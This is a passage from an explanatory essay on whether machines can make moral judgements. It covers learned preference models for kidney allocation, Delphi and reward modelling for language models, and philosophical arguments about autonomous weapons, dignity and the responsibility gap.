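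Using the scores to break ties made a large difference to some patients. In 20 simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. The ordinary algorithm treated all profiles alike, but with the scores, the software matched pairs with the top profile nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom one. Almost all of this effect was on pairs who were hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) changed little, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact scores. The team presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against applying these scores to real patients.

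### Delphi and later language models

Researchers can list the relevant traits beforehand when the choices concern cars or kidneys. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021, instead judged situations described in ordinary sentences. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people who are paid to do small tasks online. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong, although nobody had written a rule for such cases. On examples it had not seen, it matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model of the period. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

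That lead soon shrank. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reported 79.5% for the later GPT-4, and 82.8% for GPT-3 once its prompt included worked examples. Delphi had trained on judgements from the same collection used in the test, so some of its remaining lead may come from familiarity with how these particular crowdworkers judged and phrased things. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans, and the researchers themselves reported that Delphi had pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures.

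General-purpose language models now give moral advice without a dedicated system like Delphi. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, including novels, sermons, court rulings and arguments between strangers. To predict such text well, the model has to learn what people tend to write after a description of a theft or a rescue. At this stage it can continue a text from almost any moral outlook. Developers then train it on sample answers that people have written, which narrows the range of outlooks it expresses.

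After that, people compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one. Developers commonly fit a second model to these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula in a different notation. Each answer gets a reward *r*, and its score *s* is *e* to the power of *r*. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with higher rewards, so the formula used to rank eight kidney patients also helps to shape a chatbot's answers to questions about euthanasia.

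Freedman's respondents knew that they were ranking patients, whereas people who rate chatbot answers also consider accuracy, tone and helpfulness. A model trained on those ratings therefore learns the raters' moral views mixed with their other preferences. Some developers use another model to compare some of the answers according to written principles, which brings back some of the rule-writing that learning was supposed to avoid.

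Developers can also train a finished model further on a specific moral question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose who should receive a kidney. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Without extra training, the models had different priorities from people and were seldom undecided. Training on a small set of human decisions often brought them closer to people's choices, but did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

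### Reasons for learning from choices

The approach is attractive mainly because it can start before philosophers agree on principles. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the lack of accepted principles is the chief obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and that aggregating opinions on particular dilemmas overcomes it. People may agree about a case even when they disagree about theory. Jiang and colleagues add that a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than a short list of principles would, although they admit it leaves some.

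Examples can also cover cases that rules leave undecided. Rules against lying and against hurting someone you love don't determine whether to tell a comforting lie. A collection of judgements about such lies contains many people's answers and the details that swayed them. The hospital's formula had no term for Ana's earlier donation to her brother, but a model that reads sentences can at least take it into account. The model may still give the donation too much or too little weight, particularly if its training included nothing similar.

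A fitted model with fixed weights gives two patients with the same profile the same score at any hour, whereas a tired doctor may judge them differently. Awad and colleagues hope that machines will follow agreed moral preferences "unerringly", unlike people. Pooling many people's answers may also remove mistakes that only one person makes.

Finally, learning from choices lets more people help set a system's priorities. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights in kidney exchanges in an ad hoc way that outsiders cannot follow. A survey could include patients, donors and hospital staff. Noothigattu and some of his colleagues helped apply their method at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, with some making as many as 100 comparisons. The resulting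 models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

Participation works less well for weapons. Researchers could show people the depot and ask them to choose between the large bomb and the small missile. Anyone who picks the bomb accepts a death for every 60 additional rockets. Enough such answers would yield a learned *k*. But while kidney patients and donors can answer a survey, an army is unlikely to consult the family next to the depot. If it asks its own citizens, the people who set *k* will bear little of the risk. It could instead train the model on its officers' past decisions, but the model would copy any disregard for civilians in them.

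### Majority preference and moral truth

Critics argue that a model of majority preferences will repeat the majority's moral errors. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, hold that average judgement is a poor substitute for ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent from accepted norms. A model that had learned the average view in a slave-owning society would have labelled slavery acceptable. They also reject the defence that Delphi merely describes opinion, arguing that labelling an action wrong prescribes what people ought to do.

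*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone could tell whether a decision drawn from crowd data is moral. Delphi's 92.8% measures agreement with crowdworkers, so it does not answer this question. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, which need not be ethical.

One reply treats votes as evidence. If a dilemma has a right answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is the best case for the claim that errors cancel out. But if a shared prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger survey will make a wrong majority even more likely. The link between economic inequality and the preference for high-status characters suggests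 that the Moral Machine's visitors did not err independently.

A better reply from supporters is to limit what the learned model may decide. Noothigattu and colleagues would consult theirs only when the car cannot avoid the accident and the law does not settle what to do. Jiang and colleagues appeal to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. He later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgements, and that the judgements can also correct the principles. Under this approach, a ban on discrimination would override people's judgements. This answers much of the objection, but somebody then has to choose and write down the principles, so supporters can no longer claim to do without moral theory.

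For some decisions, supporters could also defend the method without claiming that its results are morally true. Members of a kidney exchange might accept a tie-break because they had a say in it, much as citizens accept a tax they voted against. This defence requires a vote among the people the decision affects, and the Moral Machine's visitors and Freedman's online respondents were not those people.

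### Who decides which traits can count

A model can learn weights only for the traits in the survey. The Moral Machine website asked about social status, so the system Noothigattu and colleagues built from its data takes into account whether a victim is an executive. They acknowledge that including sex and profession is contentious, and that the site left out probabilities and degrees of injury.

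Respondents who think that status should not matter can ignore it in their answers, but the model can still use it, because averaging treats their objection as a lack of preference. Suppose seven people in ten give status a weight of 0 and the other three give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3, so when two victims are otherwise equal, the car saves the one with higher status.

Freedman and colleagues have a partial answer, since they asked the public which traits should count before asking how much. Few people thought race should count, and the profiles left it out. But the researchers still made many of the decisions. They sorted the free answers into categories, used only the first three, and chose drinking to stand for all health-related behaviour. Their question also gave age as an example, which they concede probably encouraged people to name it. Under their scheme, neither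 Boris's two children nor his six years of waiting would help him. Leaving race out also does not guarantee equal treatment. If heavy drinking is more common in one ethnic group than in another, a penalty for drinking will shift kidneys from the first group to the second.

Delphi and the language models do not use a fixed list of traits, because users can describe any feature of a case in words. Their developers instead choose the texts and the people who judge them. Talat and colleagues found that all of Delphi's source collections drew at least partly on the discussion site Reddit, and that the training material mixed moral judgements with other kinds. For instance, Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is more unwise than immoral.

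Supporters can fairly say that a committee writing rules also chooses which traits count, often with less public input. In a small model like Freedman's, that choice is at least easy to find and change. A patient who thinks drinking should not count can ask the exchange to drop it and recompute the scores. Someone who suspects that a language model ranks heavy drinkers lower has to test it with pairs of invented patients.

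## The view that judgement cannot be reduced to rules or data

A long line of philosophers denies that moral judgement has a content that someone can extract and pass on. People who write rules for machines and people who fit models to human choices both assume that it does. The philosophers' oldest arguments are about human beings and predate the computer by centuries, so applying them to machines takes some care, especially when the machine learns from examples.

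### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, and argued that rules cannot provide this ability.

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person must judge whether the case falls under the rule.
2. A second rule might explain how to judge this, but the person would then have to judge how the second rule applies.
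3. The same is true of a third rule and of every later one.
4. Rules alone therefore never lead to a verdict, and at some point the person must simply judge.

Kant concluded that judgement is a talent which people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

Arkin's ethical governor blocks attacks close to a cultural landmark. Suppose a village holds its funerals on a football pitch. Programmers could define a landmark as any site on an official list, or as any place where people hold ceremonies. Under the second definition, someone would have to decide whether a weekly match with an anthem is a ceremony.

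Kant's argument is sound, but it shows less about machines than it seems to. A computer's circuits carry out its instructions without needing a further rule for how to apply them, much as a thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees without considering whether the room feels cold. The regress stops there, whether or not the result makes sense. The governor will return some verdict on the football pitch, but only someone who understands what the rule is for can say whether it was applied correctly. Human brains are physical too, and they don't work through endless rules either. The argument therefore shows that judging takes something besides rules, but not what that is or that only humans have it.

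In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant also distinguished "determining" judgement, in which we start with a rule and decide whether a case falls under it, from "reflecting" judgement, in which we start with a case and look for the general idea it calls for. A doctor who sees that Ana's earlier donation to her brother matters, before any rule covers it, is using reflecting judgement.

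### Aristotle, McDowell and the unforeseen case

Aristotle described the problem that a case like Ana's poses for a general rule. He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and human affairs vary, so even a good law will sometimes give the wrong result. He attributed this to the subject matter rather than to any error by the lawgiver. His remedy was equity, in which a judge corrects the law by saying what the lawgiver would have said if present. He compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

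John McDowell, a philosopher influenced by Aristotle, extended the point from law to morality in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He held that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. He found it implausible that any "reasonably adult moral outlook" could be codified as a set of principles, even principles that a person applies without noticing. The legal scholar John Danaher quotes the passage in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). However subtle the code, McDowell argued, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong. This is uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a person of good judgement would do in every case.

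McDowell supported the thesis with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1,000 and then 1,004, 1,008, and believes he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can offer another formula, but the pupil can misread that one too. People agree on how to continue because they share reactions and a sense of what counts as similar. McDowell reasoned that if even arithmetic depends on this, nobody should expect moral knowledge to rest on rules that can be applied without it.

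Utilitarians can resist McDowell's premise. Their belief that the right action is whatever produces the most happiness is already a finite code, one sentence long. If the code gives a result that strikes people as wrong, a utilitarian can say that their reactions are at fault. But the code is of limited help to a programmer. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill accepted that practical rules of conduct "cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions", and somebody would still have to estimate all the effects of bombing the depot and decide what counts as happiness.

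Even if McDowell is right, people won't necessarily do better than an imperfect code. Paul Meehl, who compared experts with formulas, gave the example of an equation that predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person will ignore the equation. But people also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a hospital's formula gets 97 of 100 allocations right and fails in three unusual cases like Ana's. If doctors are allowed to override it, they correct two of these but also make unjustified exceptions in five ordinary cases, so the hospital makes six mistakes instead of three.

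A hospital can look for a better way to handle exceptions, such as letting a doctor propose one and asking a colleague to check it. Equity requires someone to be present when an unusual case arises, and an army cannot provide that person once an autonomous weapon is out of radio contact. The claim that moral judgement cannot be codified therefore counts more heavily against the weapon, although it applies equally to medicine and war.

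### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists imagined a computer treating several hundred patients an hour.

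In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. For him, deciding means calculating an answer by some procedure, so a machine can do it. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on what a person cares about. Once the hospital has set *w*, software can decide between Ana and Boris, but setting *w* was a choice. Weizenbaum took the contrast between judgement and calculation from Hannah Arendt's essay on the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War leaked in 1971. Arendt wrote that the officials who attached percentages to risks "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum added that in the same war computers had in effect selected villages for bombing, while the officers who operated them had no idea how the machines worked.

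Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give machines tasks that require someone who shares human concerns, even if machines can perform them. He reasoned that intelligence grows out of a particular life, and that a machine has no body like ours, no childhood and no death to fear, so whatever intelligence it acquires will be alien to those concerns. He conceded that computers could produce judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and he set no limit on how intelligent they might become, so a better computer would not refute his argument. He also put the conclusion in a more cautious form that does depend on the state of technology, writing that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody should *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom.

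Language models challenge Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. A hospital can ask one what *w* should be and get a number with reasons. Weizenbaum could reply that the model is still calculating, using other people's words, but then the distinction would depend on how an answer is produced rather than on the kind of question. People also get many of their values from what others have told them. The distinction is more useful for assigning responsibility. If the hospital adopts the model's figure, it has chosen that figure and cannot defend it to Ana by saying that a computer worked it out.

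### Whether a machine that learns escapes the argument

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to autonomous weapons on the ground that moral judgement cannot be codified. Danaher reconstructs their argument as follows.

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
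2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors focused mainly on the second premise. They thought the first was fairly obvious because programmers have to give a robot step-by-step instructions. They also relied on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that formal rules could not reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. If they are right, the conclusion holds for all future machines as well as present ones.

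Danaher disputes the first premise, since a machine that learns from examples forms its own generalisations. He adds that engineers might one day copy a human brain in silicon without stating any moral principle. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950 by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. Similarly, a neural network runs on exact arithmetic, but its programmers need not have written any rule about lying or kidneys.

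"Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, offers a positive reason to think that moral judgement could be learned. They were arguing against particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a feature which counts in favour of one action may count against another, so good judgement does not depend on general principles. The paper's argument concerns human learners.

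1. Two cases that are alike in every factual respect are also alike morally.
2. People learn what "right" means from a finite number of cases and go on to apply the word to new ones, and others can follow what they mean.
3. They could not do this if right actions had no factual pattern in common, because part of a patternless list gives no clue to the rest.
4. Right actions therefore share a factual pattern, even if nobody can state it.

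The pattern in moral judgements could be too intricate for anyone to write down and still be learnable by a machine. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few can say which rule it breaks. If moral judgement is similar, McDowell would be right that people cannot codify it but wrong about what a machine can learn.

A finite set of examples always fits more than one pattern. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the formula 2*n*, which gives 8 next, but they also fit 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3), which gives 14. Children say 8 because humans tend to find the same continuation natural. A trained model has its own tendencies, which come from its design and training. These may match human tendencies in a million ordinary cases and differ in the first unusual one. War produces many unusual cases, and an enemy has a motive to create more. Larger and more varied sets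 of examples reduce this danger, and tests on unfamiliar cases can reveal a difference, but no number of tests can rule one out.

McDowell's followers can also question whether the pattern is factual. A slap, a joke at a funeral and a week of silence can all be cruel, but neutral descriptions of them may show nothing in common. Perhaps only someone who already understands cruelty can see what unites them. This would have been a serious obstacle for a program that began with neutral descriptions, such as the distance between a target and a building. It is a smaller obstacle for language models, because their training text is full of words like "cruel" and "kind". They can learn how people use these words without first finding neutral equivalents, although they also learn how people misuse them.

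Kant's problem also arises for models that learn from data. Training a model on examples removes the need to write a moral code, but somebody still has to judge whether the patient or the battlefield at hand is similar enough to those examples for the model's verdict to be trusted. Engineers can train a second model to flag unfamiliar cases, but then somebody has to judge when to rely on the second model.

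### Experience, relationships and a stake in the outcome

Some critics accept that a machine could learn the patterns in people's judgements but deny that this would amount to moral knowledge. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, discusses a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg to combine ethical rules with survey data about which features of a case matter, and then correct the data for bias. Their example is also kidney allocation. DeVita replies that people become moral by living with others, not by studying a record of choices and outcomes. They see how their conduct affects others and come to understand what people owe one another.

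DeVita's main case is an emergency department after a motorway pile-up, with more casualties than the staff can treat. The doctors go back and forth between the medical facts and the claims of each patient, revising their view as people arrive or get worse. DeVita holds that this mixture is too complex to compute. This is a risky prediction about technology, since machines have repeatedly done things people had called too complex for them. He also points to lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged part in a suicide and a killing. If the allegations are true, a widely used product failed terribly, which is a strong reason not to put it in charge of an emergency department. But they don't show that every later system must fail too, and DeVita allows that problems of reliability and transparency may be temporary.

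One reading of the appeal to experience is that nobody can acquire moral knowledge in any other way. Researchers can test this by checking whether a system without such experience judges badly in new situations. The claim is not obviously true, because most people who form a view about the ammunition depot have never lived next to one. They rely on what others have said and written about being bombed, and language models are trained on far more of that testimony than any person could read.

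Alternatively, living among other people may be part of what moral knowledge is. In that case, no test result could count against the claim, because a machine that gave perfect verdicts would still lack the knowledge. But Boris could reasonably ask why this should matter to him if the machine ranks patients correctly. His best reason to care would be that he also wants a doctor who knows what six years of waiting does to a family.

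A related argument is that a machine has nothing to lose. If Boris dies, a surgeon may lie awake or face an inquiry, while the software processes the next patient. But a stake in the outcome does not always improve judgement. A surgeon whose brother is on the waiting list has to leave the decision to someone else, and a medical reviewer who earns a bonus for each refusal has a reason to refuse treatment that patients need. The argument therefore has to rest on concern for everyone the decision affects, which several philosophers think requires consciousness or moral emotion. On that view, better performance alone would never qualify a machine to judge, though evidence that it had feelings might.

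### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which is meant to survive even if a weapon always reaches the correct verdict.

1. Those who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take something to be a reason, which requires an attitude like belief or a conscious thought.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
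4. There is therefore always a moral reason against letting them decide whom to kill.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. A neighbouring country whose people mostly belong to that group invades, so he joins the army and kills many of its soldiers. He follows every rule of war, but he fights only because the war lets him kill them lawfully. Most people find something wrong with his conduct, and would also be uneasy about a policy of recruiting sociopaths who would follow the rules without caring about anyone's life. On this argument, an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

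The example of the racist soldier is persuasive partly because his motive makes him dangerous. If his commanders stopped watching, he might start shooting prisoners. A machine does not hate anyone, so it does not raise that worry, although other worries about its reliability remain. A surgeon who gives Boris the kidney because he dislikes Ana's ethnic group also wrongs Ana, even if Boris should have had it anyway. The wrong lies in the surgeon's contempt for her, which software that reached the same result would not have.

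Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that an army should prefer weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons to soldiers who sometimes will. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nothing guarantees it. Only an ideal soldier would be preferable on the basis of motive, and even this preference could be outweighed if the weapons saved lives.

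Burri, whom *A case for "killer robots"* quotes, avoids the issue by leaving the moral reasoning to the commander. On this view, a weapon need not deliberate if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. This approach resembles Schmitt's advance limits and handles changing circumstances just as badly. On a short mission against warships, though, the commander's reasons are arguably the reasons for the attack, just as they are when a cruise missile hits its target.

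Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough difference in error rates could outweigh their objection. Danaher compares a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary landmine escapes, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. They add that the improved mine might still be the better weapon overall.

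Technology could affect only their third premise. They had in mind machines of narrow ability, which could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for a person in conversation. A single language model can now do all of these to some degree. This breadth does not prove that a system has beliefs or takes anything to be a reason, but it removes the easy contrast between narrow machines and people on which the premise partly relied. They accepted that a machine with human moral judgement was at least possible, and thought it would raise deeply troubling questions of its own.

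### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV made several of these arguments in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching). Leo XIV (2026) declared that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concluded that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

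*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, summarises the criteria Leo sets for war. A clear chain of responsibility must always lead to a human being. Lethal force must stay under self-aware and responsible human control. Countries must also agree on a shared framework that restrains the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. Leo also writes that no algorithm can make war acceptable, so he does not suggest that meeting these criteria would.

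His conclusion assumes that every lethal decision calls for a fresh moral judgement when the weapon strikes, which the three grounds do not establish. Schmitt and Burri would reject that assumption. Leo's demand for human control of lethal force appears to rule out their limits, which a commander sets in advance. The claim that judgement is more than calculation does not rule them out, because the commander who set them has already exercised judgement.

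The grounds also differ in how far they depend on technology. Future developments could most easily weaken the argument from conscience if conscience means a capacity that a machine might acquire, though a Catholic who believes that only humans can have a conscience would reject that possibility. The argument from personal responsibility does not depend on how well machines perform, so it belongs with the arguments that a machine must not decide on death even if it judges well. The argument from recognising the other as a person raises a difficulty about existing weapons. Leo warns that technology which allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" makes conflict easier to start, but soldiers who fire artillery at map coordinates do not see a face either. His warning is consistent, but the same objection applies to much of modern warfare as well as to autonomous weapons.

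The word "irreversible" extends the argument to medicine. Surgeons cannot take Boris's kidney back and give it to Ana. An insurer can reverse a refusal of rehabilitation, but the patient may never regain what they lost while waiting. A strict reading of Leo's rule would forbid a hospital to let software allocate kidneys by a published formula, even one that patients and doctors had agreed on. A looser reading would allow it, because the people who agreed on *w* had exercised the judgement. Kant and Aristotle would ask who is there to judge the case when a patient like Ana arrives.

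Leo XIV nevertheless accepts that instilling values in AI systems matters. This fits with his prohibition, because software that never makes the final decision can still influence it. An officer who must approve every strike will see only the targets that the software proposes. If the software has learned to ignore a family living next to a targeted depot, the officer may never have the chance to consider them.

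## The view that a machine must not decide on death even if it judges well

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that always told soldiers from civilians and never caused excessive harm. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical objections "independent of technological capability".

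Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism". Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for a treaty requiring that a human being always make the decision to use lethal force against another. Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion, partly by appealing to conscience.

### Dignity

In 2013, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings was Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) urged states to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they agreed on a policy. He warned the Human Rights Council of "mechanical slaughter". The council's debate on his report was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

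Heyns had several practical worries, but his argument from principle sets them aside. He supposes that the weapons comply with the law of war and save lives on average, and asks whether it is still inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If it is, he says, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

1. Whoever takes a life should deliberate about it and take on the moral cost of the death.
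2. Machines cannot do this, because they "lack morality and mortality".
3. A human being somewhere must therefore make the decision to use lethal force.

This protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, whereas proportionality gives soldiers no protection. Heyns finds the same idea in existing law. The Hague Convention requires that a person command any combatant, and courts around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence.

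Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, went further and argued for an international prohibition in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He holds that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that this is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

Heyns and Asaro seem to differ on whether a commander may send an autonomous weapon against two warships in an empty stretch of sea. The commander has considered whether to kill their crews, which might satisfy Heyns's demand for a human decision "somewhere", but Asaro's wording seems to require a separate decision about each attack. Heyns does not fully explain what would be enough. He accepts that people will set the weapons' goals and switch them on, but still describes the machines as deciding.

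The usual reply is that ordinary weapons don't consider their victims either. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has made this point, and it also appears in the debate that Sharkey (2018) reviews. A shell kills whoever is standing where it lands. It is hard to see how killing a soldier with a shell respects his dignity more than killing him just as quickly with an autonomous weapon.

Heyns accepts part of this comparison, since he says landmines' lack of moral capacity was among the reasons for banning them. But most states have not banned artillery. He could reply that the gunner considered the attack, though not each victim. But the commander who sent the weapon against the two warships did the same. These cases differ from a weapon that searches a city for a week in how much a person knew about who would die. The dignity argument is therefore much stronger against long, open-ended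 missions than against short, confined ones, and it supports limits on autonomous weapons better than it supports a complete ban.

Heyns also reports the charge that such weapons treat people like vermin. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that war between humans is seldom humane, and that machines are often more precise. *Crimes of Dispassion* responds that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who order it, because it turns killing into an authorised routine and weakens their moral restraint. This may be true, but it is a claim about human behaviour that researchers could test. If officers who used these weapons were as restrained as others, the claim would fail, but Heyns's argument from principle would not be affected.

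### The responsibility gap

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths this aircraft causes.

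The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrongly. If it learns from experience, its choices also go beyond anything they specified, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* adds that even the people who code a learning system may not understand how it reaches its decisions. The commander sent the aircraft on its mission, but the more autonomous it is, the less the commander's orders determine what it attacks. Sparrow thought the machine could not be held responsible either, because that would require being able to punish it, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine's behaviour causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

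Heyns found similar difficulties in law. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it would happen and did nothing, but they may not understand a weapon's programming well enough to be held responsible under this test. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so in a foreign country and would often lack the money.

One of several solutions Heyns lists is to assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon. A commander would sign for the weapon and answer for whatever it did. He also suggests that the weapons record their operations and that someone review the footage after every lethal use.

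The commander's signature determines who will face an inquiry, but whether it is fair to blame the commander depends on what he or she could have known. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 200 strikes. A commander who releases it knowing this has chosen that risk and can fairly be asked to defend the choice. If nobody has tested the aircraft properly, releasing it is reckless, and the commander is again to blame. These two cases cover much of what worried Sparrow.

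The remaining case is a failure that careful testing did not reveal. Armies already face this with ordinary weapons. If a bomb's steering fin jams and the bomb hits a school, there may be no one to blame, although the state can compensate the families. Sparrow could object that his aircraft, unlike a jammed fin, selected its victims. But if the aircraft isn't a moral agent, as he holds, its selection is closer to a malfunction than to a crime. Supporters of "tracing", who require that a system's actions lead back to a person who understands it, want designers to prevent such gaps in responsibility.

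Sparrow's argument is also weakest against a weapon that never errs, because such a weapon would commit no crimes. Heyns says that autonomous weapons could leave a vacuum of moral as well as legal responsibility. On this view, even a lawful killing should be the act of a person who will own up to it. This demand is reasonable, but it rests on the dignity argument and has the same difficulty with shells and warships.

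In health care the gap is usually easier to close. An insurer that lets software refuse rehabilitation is a known company, and a regulator can make it liable for every refusal. The hospital board that set *w* can answer for Ana's place in the ranking, even if no member had heard of her.

### Recognition

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 philosophical article, that letting a machine sentence a defendant to life in prison, or deny a patient insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment, would wrong that person even if the decision were correct.

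Susienka's argument relies on "recognition respect", the American philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks that a grave decision about someone shows this respect only if a person bears its moral weight, which requires adopting the decision as their own and knowing what it will mean for that particular life. A machine might arrive at the same sentence as a judge, but she holds that it lacks the self-consciousness, emotion and shared vulnerability needed to bear this weight. A judge who merely reads out the machine's result does not bear it either.

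This differs from a responsibility gap because someone is already responsible. The defendant has a judge and the patient has a doctor, and the judge and doctor have duties that come with their roles. Susienka argues that something is lost when they hand those duties to a machine, even if the outcome is correct and it is clear who can be sued.

She believes that people who hand over decisions lose something too. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to ask whether the law should be so harsh. If software imposes it, fewer people will have occasion to ask. Citizens who leave such decisions to machines may also stop feeling responsible for their society.

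Susienka further objects that a model judges people by statistics about others, when each person deserves a judgement about their own case. This objection is less convincing, because Boris's expected gain of 7 years comes from records of similar patients whether a surgeon or a computer reports it. The surgeon contributes by asking whether Boris differs from those patients in some way that matters.

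A harder problem is that the people concerned may prefer the machine. Someone from a group that judges have treated unfairly for decades may care more about an unbiased sentence than about being recognised by the judge. Susienka concedes this, and would not stop such a person from choosing an AI judge. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and leaves public debate to settle which decisions should carry a right to a human decision-maker. Her position is therefore more moderate than Heyns's, since she allows that people can give up recognition and that other benefits can outweigh it.

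Susienka's argument also fits medicine better than war. She sets weapons aside because the argument depends on existing relationships, and the officer who orders a strike on the ammunition depot has none with the family next door and will not explain the decision to them. An insurer's medical reviewer falls somewhere in between. If she signs hundreds of refusals for patients she has never met, her name on the letter gives each of them very little recognition.

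An insurer could do better at moderate cost. Its software could approve treatments automatically, since few patients will mind if no person considered an approval. When the software recommended a refusal, a doctor would study the case, decide for herself whether to refuse, and tell the patient herself.

### The people a machine would have spared

The most serious objection to all three arguments is that acting on them may cause deaths. Heyns reports the view that if autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them. Some human rights groups have said the same about guided bombs.

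In an invented example, an army plans 100 strikes in a district where 10,000 civilians live. If soldiers choose the targets, 40 civilians will die, and if autonomous weapons choose them, 25 will. Using the weapons would save 30 of the 40 civilians whom the soldiers would kill, but it would also kill 15 others who would otherwise have survived.

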